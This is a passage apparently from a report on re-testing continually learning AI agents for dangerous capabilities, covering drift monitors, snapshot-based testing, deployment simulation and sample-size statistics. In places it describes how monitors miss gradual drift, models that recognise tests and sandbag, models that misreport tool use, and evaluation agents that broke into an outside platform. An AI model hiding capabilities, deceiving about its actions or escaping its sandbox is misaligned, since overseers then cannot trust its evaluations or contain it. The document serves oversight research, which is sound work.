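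Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that share information and update their memories. A monitor with a fixed baseline kept raising alarms as the agents learned legitimately. A monitor whose baseline moved with recent behaviour avoided most of these alarms but missed an agent that gradually turned harmful. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

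Retesting partly solves this problem, because an alarm need only lead to a test. The baseline stays fixed until an instance passes a full reassessment, then moves to the state that passed. Legitimate learning therefore requires an occasional test, and gradual change alone cannot move the baseline. Passing one of the lighter checks should not move it, because small changes could then shift it step by step. A pass also does not restore the original safety margin, so an instance that passes with half its margin left should have a tighter limit on further change.

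Testers also have to record the baseline when they run the full test, not estimate it later from ordinary use. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, performance began to decline at the first turn of a conversation, before the period meant to define normal behaviour. A detector calibrated on that period would have treated part of the decline as normal.

### Drift bounds

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's article, Barez suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its evaluated state and would automatically trigger a new evaluation if it exceeded that distance. Barez does not specify how to measure the distance and acknowledges that the idea is not fully developed.

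In symbols, let $d(z, z_0)$ be the distance between an instance's present state $z$ and its tested state $z_0$, and let $C$ be its dangerous capability. A limit on distance guarantees safety only if capability cannot rise faster than some known rate $L$ per unit of distance:

$$C(z) - C(z_0) \le L \cdot d(z, z_0).$$

If capability could rise by at most $L$ points per unit of distance, an instance with a safety margin of $m$ points could move up to $m/L$ units before it needed another test. For example, if $L$ were 2 and $m$ were 10, the limit would be 5 units.

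Nobody has a value of $L$ for a language model with memory, and a useful one may not exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn, as a plausible risk rather than a finding, that tiny differences in a learning system's state or inputs could grow into large differences in its behaviour, as they do in weather systems.

Simple measures of how much stored memory has changed, such as word count, are inadequate. An assistant might add a thousand notes about restaurants and gain no dangerous ability, while a single document explaining how to get past a particular technical obstacle could matter a great deal, even though the notes are a much larger change by word count. The distance between two sets of weights has a similar defect, because it adds up the changes regardless of their effects.

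Measuring drift by behaviour is more promising. Helm and colleagues asked each simulated agent the same questions at different times, converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how far those numbers had moved. The restaurant notes would not affect this measure if the questions had nothing to do with food, but neither would the dangerous document unless some question made the assistant use it. Exceeding a drift bound can therefore be a reason to test an instance, but staying within the bound does not justify skipping the test.

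### Looking inside the model

Barez's other proposal is to monitor the mechanisms that produce safe behaviour. Interpretability research tries to identify the features inside a network that carry out particular functions. If researchers knew, say, the 50 features that implement refusal, they could check those features after every batch of updates instead of trying an enormous range of prompts. The check might also give earlier warning, because a mechanism could decay considerably before the model failed behavioural tests. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) includes the accidental unlearning of safety training among the risks of continual learning, and such a check could detect it.

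But it would not detect a new skill, which can grow while refusals stay as firm as before. To detect that, researchers would have to find the mechanism behind the skill. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, holds that monitoring a model's internals can reveal a capability earlier than behavioural tests when the underlying mechanism forms before the capability shows in behaviour. Researchers would need to know which mechanism to look for, and this approach only covers changes in the network. An instance that had learned only through memory would have the same weights as before, so researchers would have to monitor the network's activity while it read its notes.

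Barez says no mature methods exist for following such structures as a model learns. Xie recommends basing monitoring on the observable record of interactions and treating internal measurements as an optional refinement, because these measurements are usually specific to one model and may not be available for deployed systems.

### Medical devices that may change without new review

Medical device regulators already have a procedure for products that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to get such changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control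 Plan* (2024; current edition August 2025) explains how to write one for a device that uses AI.

In a plan, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one and what criteria each must meet, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without further review, as long as it follows the plan. This applies even to changes that software makes automatically, which the guidance calls "continuous learning". A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can then have it seized or seek a court order.

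A trigger lists the changes that require a new test and allows all others, whereas these plans list the changes that may go ahead and refer other significant ones to the regulator. A plan for an AI assistant might let it learn its user's writing style and calendar freely but require a test before it could save new executable code. This would protect better than a trigger against unforeseen changes, although the developer would still need a way to tell which kind of change had occurred.

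Many manufacturers gain FDA clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. A changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. This rule prevents a series of small permitted changes from shifting the baseline without review.

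Medical tasks are much easier to specify than the absence of dangerous capabilities. The FDA's examples include software that examines skin lesions and software that checks the placement of feeding tubes. Each device has a stated purpose, so its manufacturer can test new versions on cases with known answers that the software has never seen. To check that a wanted ability is still good enough, the manufacturer might set an acceptance criterion that the new version must find at least 90% of cancers (an invented figure). Testers of hazardous capabilities have to look for an unwanted ability that might be anywhere among a general-purpose system's abilities, and a low score may mean only that they did not elicit it well.

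This difference also affects a proposal in *Continual Learning in Medical Devices* (Vokinger, Feuerriegel and Kesselheim, 2021). As Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it, the paper argued for monitoring devices after approval and running standardised tests while they learn. For a device with one task, this could mean running the same labelled scans after every update and rejecting any update that lowered the score. Full tests after every change are infeasible for general-purpose systems, but the small set of harmless tasks could still be used to decide when an instance needs the full test.

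The medical precedent also rests on little experience with devices that keep learning. Only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices were reported to have been updated with new data, according to research cited in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* notes that manufacturers may not know, when they apply, which changes they will need. They might therefore write broader, less specific plans, which would weaken the protection, or submit no plan at all.

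The EU's AI Act likewise lets providers of high-risk AI systems specify some changes in advance. But some systems drift gradually as their memory accumulates, without a separate retraining event. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), it is unresolved whether such drift can count as a series of individually predetermined changes. If it cannot, a provider could specify each new tool or retrained version in advance, but not what an agent learns from its daily work.

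## Saving an adapted instance and testing the copy

When a date or an alarm calls for a test, testers should work on a copy of the instance, because hazardous questions put to the live one could end up in its memory. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Pause writing, so that the state holds still.
2. Save the state and everything else that affects how the instance behaves.
3. Remove or mask personal data.
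4. Restore the copy in isolation, where it cannot reach the internet or the user's accounts.
5. Switch learning off.
6. Run the tests.
7. Delete or archive the copy.

Engineers have built and measured several of these steps for other purposes, such as letting agents undo their mistakes. No developer is known to have run the whole procedure on users' instances to look for hazardous capabilities.

### What to save

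*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) divides what a learning agent carries forward into four parts: the weights and anything else stored on the model's side, its memory and context, its tools and skills, and its rules for organising work and passing it to other agents. A snapshot of the agent must include all four. Testers also have to record some settings that affect the instance's score but were not learned.

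| Component | What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, not just the product's name | Testers examine a different model |
| Weights or adapters | Any weights changed for this user, including adapters (small sets of extra weights loaded on top of the base model) | The copy lacks whatever the network learned |
| Memory and its retrieval index | Notes, past conversations and the index that the instance uses to search them | The copy has a note but cannot find it |
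| Skills | Saved procedures and code, with the software packages they need | A saved exploit fails to run |
| Tools and permissions | Tool definitions, and the files, accounts and networks each tool can reach | The copy knows what to do but cannot do it |
| Instructions | The developer's instructions and the user's own | The copy refuses more or less often than the original |
| Scaffold version | The code that runs the planning loop, including limits on steps and time | The copy gives up sooner than the original |
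| Sampling settings | Randomness, reasoning effort and length limits | Scores shift for reasons unrelated to learning |

Sampling settings are easy to get wrong. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which sets out a protocol for rerunning agents, recommends recording both the settings the software requested and those it sent to the model's provider. It also warns that a fixed random seed does not guarantee that a remote service will return the same output each time.

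The model version can be the hardest item to preserve. Companies change the models they host, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes software for recording agents' work, treats running the same prompt a month later as a new experiment. A snapshot of somebody's notes therefore has limited use unless the developer also keeps the old model available.

Many agents already save checkpoints, but for recovery rather than testing. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 12 checkpointing systems by what they restore. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save their own records, such as messages, intermediate results and pending steps. The coding agent Cline saves project files and can restore the task history. E2B, which rents out isolated computers called sandboxes, saves all of a sandbox's files and the memory of its running programs. A tester who relied on a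 coding agent's built-in checkpoint would get the user's project but could miss notes and skills stored elsewhere on the machine.

### Pausing while the copy is made

The parts of a snapshot must all come from the same moment. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes malware from a project, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. If a faulty restoration brings back the old files but keeps the new record, the agent may release the malware as verified. In a capability test, the same mistake could make a dangerous instance look harmless. For example, if its files were saved before it installed a scanning tool and its notes were saved afterward, the copy could fail the task because it couldn't find the tool mentioned in its notes.

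The pause can be short. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found that E2B took about 1.1 seconds to save a sandbox during software-repair tasks. Their own system took 11 milliseconds because it copies only what has changed since the previous checkpoint. It also saves files and program memory together so that they match. But if several agents share one memory store, they must all stop writing to it, and testers must decide whether the snapshot should include what the other agents contributed.

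### Masking personal data without removing the skill

A snapshot of a personal agent could contain its user's messages, health worries and passwords. Testers can filter such details out of the text, but some of them may make the instance dangerous. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system's general abilities from the particular facts it holds, such as a memorised access key, which affect what it does in specific situations.

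Suppose an agent has noted that the login page of a certain company's payroll server accepts expired tokens if the request comes from the backup machine. A filter that deletes the names of companies and machines would make the note useless, so the masked copy would fail a test that the live instance might pass.

Replacing details is better than deleting them. Testers could give the company and its machines invented names, use those names consistently in the notes, files and saved code, and build a practice server to match. Small mistakes in the replacements could still matter. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reconstructed the same agent run in two ways, and both versions passed all the main checks. In one version, the agent's current login token was identical to an earlier one, so logging out cancelled both. In the other, the tokens differed, so the earlier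 one still worked after logout. A filter that replaced two different tokens with the same placeholder could accidentally create this kind of difference.

Masking personal information in the notes also affects the retrieval index. An index built from the original text may retain traces of what the filter removed, while one rebuilt from the masked text may rank the notes differently, so the copy would retrieve different notes from the live instance. Filtering text also cannot remove personal information that the model's weights have learned.

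Testers could measure how much masking lowers performance by giving masked and unmasked copies the same harmless tasks from the relevant field and comparing their scores. Alternatively, they could test only the unmasked copy, inside a sealed system that releases scores but no text. That would protect the user better and leave the skill intact, but nobody could read the transcripts to see whether a low score came from a refusal, a missing tool or inability.

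### Isolation and simulated replacements

The copy may hold working passwords, and testers may instruct it to attack something, so it needs to run in a closed environment. Chen and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Partial isolation can fail without anyone noticing. A second paper on *NovaFabric* (2026) describes replaying ten agent runs with stored model responses instead of a live model. Only two of the replays finished. The software used stored responses for the model but not for the tools, so the agents' tool calls still went to the live environment. In a follow-up check, one replay tried to open a real network connection to the machine in the recording.

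Permissions need similar care. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, rechecks every permission when it makes a separate copy of an agent, and drops any that have been revoked, have expired or allow only limited use. This sensible safeguard can leave the copy less capable than the original. Testers who want to know what the original could do would have to supply harmless equivalents of the dropped permissions.

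A snapshot cannot include websites, email accounts, remote databases or other people's agents, because somebody else controls them. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine existing systems and found that none fully managed both an agent's own machine and the outside services it had changed. Their system records how to undo each outside change it supports, for example by restoring an overwritten database row, so that it can return to an earlier state. This works for an agent retrying its own work but not for a tester's copy, because undoing a change in a live database would undo it for the user too. *Belayer* (2026), which handles failures while agents are in training, avoids the problem by preventing agents from changing outside systems.

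Testers therefore have to provide substitutes, which can raise or lower scores. They can use a second language model to simulate the missing tools. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this on coding tasks from the company's staff. A third model saw one real and one simulated continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, the project's files as they stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

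A simulation that looks realistic may still be a poor target for an attack. A language model simulating a server has no actual software flaws, so it might accept an exploit that merely sounds plausible or reject one that would have worked. Real software on a closed network gives more reliable evidence in cyberattack tests. Simulated people can also distort results. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a review of simulated environments for agents, language models that play users can be too cooperative and too alike, which makes agents seem more competent than they are. This would especially affect a test of whether an instance can trick employees into revealing passwords.

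### Restoring a state or replaying a conversation

Testers restore an instance by loading its saved state and giving it new tasks. They replay a conversation by feeding in recorded inputs, either to reproduce what happened or to see how another model would have answered. If nobody has asked an instance to write an exploit, testers can find out whether it could by restoring it and asking for one, but not by replay alone.

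*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly recordings become useless when an agent behaves differently. The study took agents partway through software-repair tasks and rebuilt each one's environment by rerunning its past commands in a fresh container. This reproduced the environment exactly in 707 of 708 cases. The agents then continued live, some with the same model and some with a different one. When the model was changed early, the original recording matched only 3% to 8% of the remaining steps, because the new model soon took a different action and received a different response.

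Even unchanged models often departed from their own recordings at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. The smaller of the study's two models did so in at least 90% of cases and the larger in about half. The two models ran in different compressed formats, and Gonuguntla attributes the smaller model's inconsistency to how the server ran its format. Testers should therefore run each task several times on a restored copy, since a single failure may be due to chance.

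### How exact the copy has to be

Copies of a saved instance can match one another and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They ran five copies of each state, all started with the same random seed as the live run. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had not recorded how far the live run had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once it did, all the copies matched the live run.

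These differences may not matter much for a capability test, since the final grade was the same in every case. But a fixed script chose the actions, so the experiment could not show whether a language model would have behaved differently. Liu and Lu likewise found that replays matched the original runs much less often under stricter comparisons. They replayed 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and compared the printed text, database changes and final verdicts. All three matched in 42 runs, or in 68 if the software reset its random-number generator before every step. When they ignored the printed text, 66 runs matched without the reset and 70 with it. Most of the text mismatches concerned the expiry of login tokens.

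Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish repeating an instance's behavior exactly from repeating it on average. A hazardous capability test needs only the second, so the copy may use different words from the live instance, provided it succeeds equally often.

Checking this means comparing the copy with the live instance, but test tasks would change the live instance's memory. Testers could instead wait a day or two, take the tasks the user gave the live instance after the snapshot, and replay their opening requests to the copy. Suppose the live instance completed 60 of 100 such tasks and the copy completed 45. If the results are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so testers should look for something missing from the snapshot. The comparison becomes less fair as the live instance learns from the new tasks, which is a reason to keep the wait short.

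An incomplete copy lowers the sensitivity of every test run on it. Suppose, for illustration, that testers would detect a dangerous skill 80% of the time when the copy has it, but the snapshot captures the skill only 70% of the time. Overall sensitivity is then $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. With tests every six months, the mean delay in detection, excluding the time the test takes, would rise from 4.5 months to 7.7. This calculation assumes that each snapshot has an independent chance of capturing the skill. If the software omits the folder that holds the skill every time, repeating the test does not help.

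### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI replays conversations on a large scale to predict how a new model will behave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. Automated graders then count undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use. After the release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations to check the forecast.

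Williams and colleagues tested the method on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, which is the reported 92% accuracy. OpenAI's usual test, which reuses prompts that have caused trouble before, was correct in 7. Across all the categories tracked, the simulation's accuracy was 84%.

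The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. Some errors were far larger. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simple forecast that each rate would stay as it was for the previous model. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average by the measure they had chosen in advance.

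Deployment Simulation predicts how often a new model will misbehave, and does not measure the dangerous capability of adapted instances. It runs the new model on existing conversations, whereas reassessment tests what an adapted instance can do as a result of its accumulated experience. The simulation also examines only one response to whatever users happened to ask. If an instance had learned to write exploits but its user had never asked for one, the conversations would contain no sign of it. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages and says that it cannot replace targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

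Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself, so any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation rather than the model. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Testers of adapted instances could run the same check before drawing conclusions from a restored copy.

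### Keeping tests out of memory

If learning stays on during a hazardous capability test, the system answers the fortieth question after learning from the previous 39. Its score might rise through practice, or fall because it has learned to be more cautious with such questions. Testing a live instance would do more damage, because a system that passes the test could leave a working exploit among the user's saved skills.

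Deleting an agent's notes after a test may not remove their effects, because a note can become part of a summary, which can then shape a rule that the agent follows in other tasks. Chen and colleagues reviewed hundreds of papers on agents that learn and found little evidence on how to repair such effects.

Stopping the copy from writing anything would solve this but could hide a capability. An agent that spends hours attacking a practice network, for example, may do worse than the user's instance if it can't write down what it has tried. Testers could let the copy take notes during a task, then discard them and restore the original snapshot before the next task. Dong and colleagues measured restore times of less than half a second on E2B and about 2 milliseconds on DeltaBox, so using a fresh copy for every task is practical, at least for files and running programs.

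Testers also have reason to do one extra run with learning on. A patient user could do harm with an instance that fails at first but succeeds on its fifth attempt because it saved what it learned from the first four. That run needs its own copy, and testers should report its score separately. They should also keep all test transcripts out of the training data for later models, or the next version may already have been trained on the questions.

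### Models that recognise tests

A model that detects it is being tested may hide what it can do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, September 2026), a study with authors from the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest. Several newer models have since replaced Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer overall, so current models may well do better.

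Conventional tests are easy to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled as evaluations at least 98.9% of those from each group of standard tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of transcripts from Deployment Simulation.

This suggests that a restored instance, surrounded by its own notes and files, would be less likely than a bare model to detect a test. But the notes could also make a test more obvious. If an assistant has spent six months planning meals, a question about how to culture a virus is out of character for its user. Where possible, testers could reduce the contrast by basing the hazardous task on the instance's usual work. Text that testers have altered may also reveal the test. Li and colleagues found that conversations kept detectable traces of the model that first wrote them, even after another model had rewritten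 up to nine of the latest messages. Notes that a language model had rewritten to mask personal data might be detectable in the same way.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), published in October, cites a study in which only 5 of 25 models had a "compliance gap" of more than 1%. The gap measures how differently a model treats requests when it believes it is being observed. The paper also cites research in which openly mentioning a test had little effect on what models did. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one frontier model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being evaluated.

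Reading a model's reasoning will not catch every case of test awareness. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized". Williams and colleagues found no explicit statements about being tested for alignment in GPT-5.2's reasoning during standard capability tests, though the model could identify almost all of those tests when asked.

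For a hazardous capability test, the main worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One warning sign would be that the copy handles difficult legitimate security work but fails much easier steps in an attack. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which safety-related behaviour changed when researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with being tested. Testers with access to the network's internals could expose a hidden skill by running the hazardous test with and without that suppression, although suppression might also damage the model's performance.

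### Consent and deletion

OpenAI's precedent on consent covers only part of what reassessment would need. For the main Deployment Simulation experiments, the company used conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models, and automatically removed identifying information first. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, and published only aggregate results. Consent to that use is much narrower than consent to let testers copy a personal agent with all its memories and ask the copy to plan an attack. A developer could ask for that permission separately, in plain terms, but people with something to hide would probably refuse, which affects the choice of instances to capture.

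A user's consent also cannot cover everyone else whose data is in the snapshot. An agent with access to an inbox holds messages from people who may never have used the product. In a company's deployment, the employer might agree to testing on behalf of staff who would object. If only the user holds the encryption key, as in the version of Muse that Meta has announced, the developer would need the user's help to make a readable copy.

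Deleting the snapshot after the test protects privacy best, but testers may need it later to try a better way of eliciting a capability, or to find out what caused a gain by removing one component at a time. An outside auditor may also want to repeat the test. A compromise would be to keep each snapshot until the next one has been tested, encrypt it and record everyone who opens it. Existing software will not enforce this time limit by itself. According to Wu and colleagues, LangGraph and Cline set no default limit on how long they keep checkpoints, and E2B keeps snapshots until somebody deletes them.

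Investigators most need the snapshots that fail the test, but those snapshots would do the most harm if stolen. A thief who also had the base model, or an account with its provider, could restore a snapshot as often as they liked, on as many machines as they could afford. Developers would therefore need to protect these snapshots more like their unreleased weights than like ordinary customer data.

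## Choosing which users' and organisations' instances to test

Testers cannot snapshot and examine every instance of a popular product, but a random sample lets them draw conclusions about the instances they leave out. If they mainly want to catch dangerous instances, they do better to focus on the users and organisations that seem most likely to have them. Both approaches require a list of instances to choose from.

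### The sampling list

Before choosing which instances to test, testers should list each separate adapted state as its own entry, because one account can hold several memories and several agents can share one memory.

A developer would probably start from its records of active accounts. Such a list omits four kinds of instance:

- Deleted instances: if users tend to delete dangerous instances sooner than harmless ones, a sample of the survivors underestimates how many dangerous ones there have been.
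- Dormant instances: a list of accounts active in the past month leaves out an agent that its owner last used in spring, although the owner can resume it at any time with its memory intact.
- Self-hosted instances: people who download a model's weights can run agents on their own machines, and the developer doesn't know how many exist.
- Customer-controlled instances: a company may run the model in its own cloud with its own memory store, so the developer knows the customer but can't count or open the instances.

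Test results apply only to instances on the list from which the sample is drawn. Suppose a product has a million instances and the list holds 900,000 of them. If tests on a sample show that at most 0.1% of the listed instances are dangerous, up to 900 of them could be dangerous. The tests show nothing about the other 100,000 instances, and a larger sample from the same list would not change that.

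Refusals cause a similar gap, because the results cover only users who let testers copy their instances, and users who seek a dangerous result will probably refuse.

Two studies of ChatGPT memory show how recruitment rules can shape a sample. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data donated by 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use to qualify. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) started with 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and kept the 1,057 who had sent more than ten messages. In the first study, 65 of the 80 donors had saved memories, compared with 766 of the 1,057 in the second. Donors with memories averaged about 16 conversations that produced a memory in the first study and 9 in the second. The first study's stricter entry rule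 may explain part of this difference, though the donors also lived in different countries. Excluding light users may matter little when testers are looking for dangerous instances, but it would distort an estimate of how common those instances are.

### What clean results can rule out

Suppose that a share $p$ of the listed instances is dangerous and that the test never makes a mistake. Each randomly chosen instance passes with probability $1-p$, so all $n$ pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

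$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the true share were any higher, fewer than one random sample in 20 would contain no instance with the problem. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

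For a product with a million instances, 300 clean results put the upper bound on the share of dangerous instances at 1%, or about 10,000 instances. With 3,000 clean results, the bound is 0.1%, or about 1,000 instances. These are the highest plausible numbers, and the true number could be zero.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same arithmetic to prompts given to a single model. For a harm rate of 1%, a model must complete 299 trials with no harmful response to keep the risk of wrongly certifying it below 5%. Kaur also audited eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

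An imperfect test weakens the bound. With sensitivity $s$, testers flag a randomly chosen instance with probability $ps$ instead of $p$, so the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}.$$

The incomplete snapshots in the previous section's example reduced sensitivity to 0.56. With that sensitivity, 3,000 clean results would still be consistent with up to about 1,800 dangerous instances in a million. Testers need a realistic value for $s$, and an average can mislead them, because $s$ is zero for any kind of skill the test can never detect. Clean results can't limit how many instances have such a skill, however many results there are.

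False alarms cause the opposite problem. A test that wrongly flags one harmless instance in a thousand would produce about three false alarms in a sample of 3,000, so a fully clean result would be rare even if nothing were wrong. Vets have the same problem with blood tests, and *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a method that sets a maximum number of positive results. If no more animals than that test positive, the vet can still be, say, 95% confident that the disease is rarer than a chosen level. Testers of AI systems can often do better by restoring the flagged snapshot and checking whether its exploit runs.

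Testing a sample of instances cannot prove that none are dangerous. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes this point about animal disease, where proving absence would require a perfect test of every animal.

### Estimating a share and finding rare cases

A sample large enough to put a low limit on the share of dangerous instances can still be much too small to find one. Suppose that 10 instances in a million are dangerous. If testers examine a random fraction $f$ of the million, each dangerous instance escapes selection with probability $1-f$, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is

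$$1-(1-f)^{10}.$$

A sample of 3,000 instances ($f = 0.003$) gives a chance of about 3%. To reach 95%, testers would have to examine about 259,000 instances, more than a quarter of the total. The figures below are illustrative and assume a perfect test except where stated.

| Random instances tested, out of a million | Dangerous instances that clean results still allow | The same with 50% sensitivity | Chance of including at least one of 10 dangerous instances |
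|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 200 | 26% |
| 259,000 | 10 | 22 | 95% |

Even the largest of these samples would include only two or three of the ten dangerous instances on average, leaving the rest in use. With 80% sensitivity, testers would need to sample about 324,000 instances for a 95% chance of flagging at least one dangerous instance. If only one instance in the million were dangerous, they would have only an 80% chance of flagging it even if they tested them all.

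Repeated sampling does not help much. If testers drew a new random sample of 3,000 instances every six months, a particular dangerous instance would have a 0.3% chance of selection in each round. With that figure as the sensitivity, the earlier formula gives a mean detection delay of $6 \times (1/0.003 - 1/2)$, or about 2,000 months (166 years).

If testers find one dangerous instance among 3,000, the best estimate of the rate is 333 per million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to about 1,900 per million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) states that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a guide to planning disease surveillance, similarly warns that one positive result does not show that a disease is more common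 than the officials' chosen threshold, although if every test is negative they can conclude with a stated confidence that it is rarer.

Measuring a share precisely takes far more tests than showing that it is probably below some level. *How many to sample?*, a statistical guide for monitoring animal welfare, gives the example of a problem that affects 1% of animals. Inspectors would need to examine 29,799 animals to expect a 95% upper limit on that share no higher than 1.1%, but only 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

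A developer should therefore choose the sample size according to the potential harm. A bound of 1,000 faulty instances in a million may be reassuring if the fault wastes users' time, but much less so if a single instance could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Instances in the same organisation

The rule of three assumes that results are independent, which is often untrue in products for businesses. It is easier to get permission from 100 tenants (organisations with their own separate deployments) and test 30 users' instances in each than to get permission from 3,000 tenants. But instances within a tenant tend to have the same instructions, tools and type of work, so testing a thirtieth adds little information to the first 29.

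Vets meet this problem when they test several cows from each herd. Stevenson explains the usual correction, which is to calculate the sample size as if the results were independent and then multiply it by a "design effect":

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Here $m$ is the number of instances tested in each tenant, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tenants. If $\rho = 0$, two instances in the same tenant are no more alike than two from different tenants. If $\rho = 1$, all the instances in a tenant give the same result.

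For 30 users in each of 100 tenants and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.2,

$$D = 1 + 29 \times 0.2 = 6.8,$$

so testers would need 6.8 times as many instances as they would with independent results. Conversely, the 3,000 instances they have tested carry about as much information as $3{,}000/6.8 \approx 441$ independent ones. Putting 441 into the rule of three gives an upper bound of roughly 0.7%, which allows about 6,800 dangerous instances in a million instead of 1,000. Spreading the same 3,000 tests over 1,500 tenants, with two users in each, would reduce $D$ to 1.2 and give the information of 2,500 independent instances.

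Unequal group sizes make the loss worse. In Stevenson's example, an aid project wants to know how many households still use the stoves it donated. If every village has 75 households and $\rho = 0.2$, surveyors need to visit 96 villages. If village sizes vary around an average of 75, they need to visit 115. Organisations differ in size much more than villages do. If testers examined an average of 30 instances per tenant, with a standard deviation of 30, Stevenson's formula would give a design effect of 12.8. The 3,000 tests would then provide only as much information as about 234 independent tests.

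Nobody seems to have measured $\rho$ for dangerous capabilities in AI instances. For non-communicable diseases, Stevenson reports typical values of 0 to 0.05 and says values above 0.4 are uncommon. Testers could estimate $\rho$ from scores on harmless tasks, but a dangerous skill might be more concentrated in a few tenants than ordinary coding ability is.

Shared memory makes the comparison with non-communicable diseases doubtful, because one instance can pass on what it learns to others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses how goals and values could spread through shared memory banks or shared weight updates, and gives the early example of Claude Code agents that work on the same task and read the same file of notes. Skills could spread the same way. If 30 agents use one memory store and have the same tools, $\rho$ is close to 1 for anything they learn from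 it, and testing one of them is almost as informative as testing all 30. Testers could then use the other 29 tests on agents with different stores.

A clean sample also goes out of date faster when a skill can spread between instances. Suppose 3,000 clean results indicate that at most 0.1% of instances have the skill, and shared memory then doubles the number with it every week. After seven weeks, about 13% of instances could have it.

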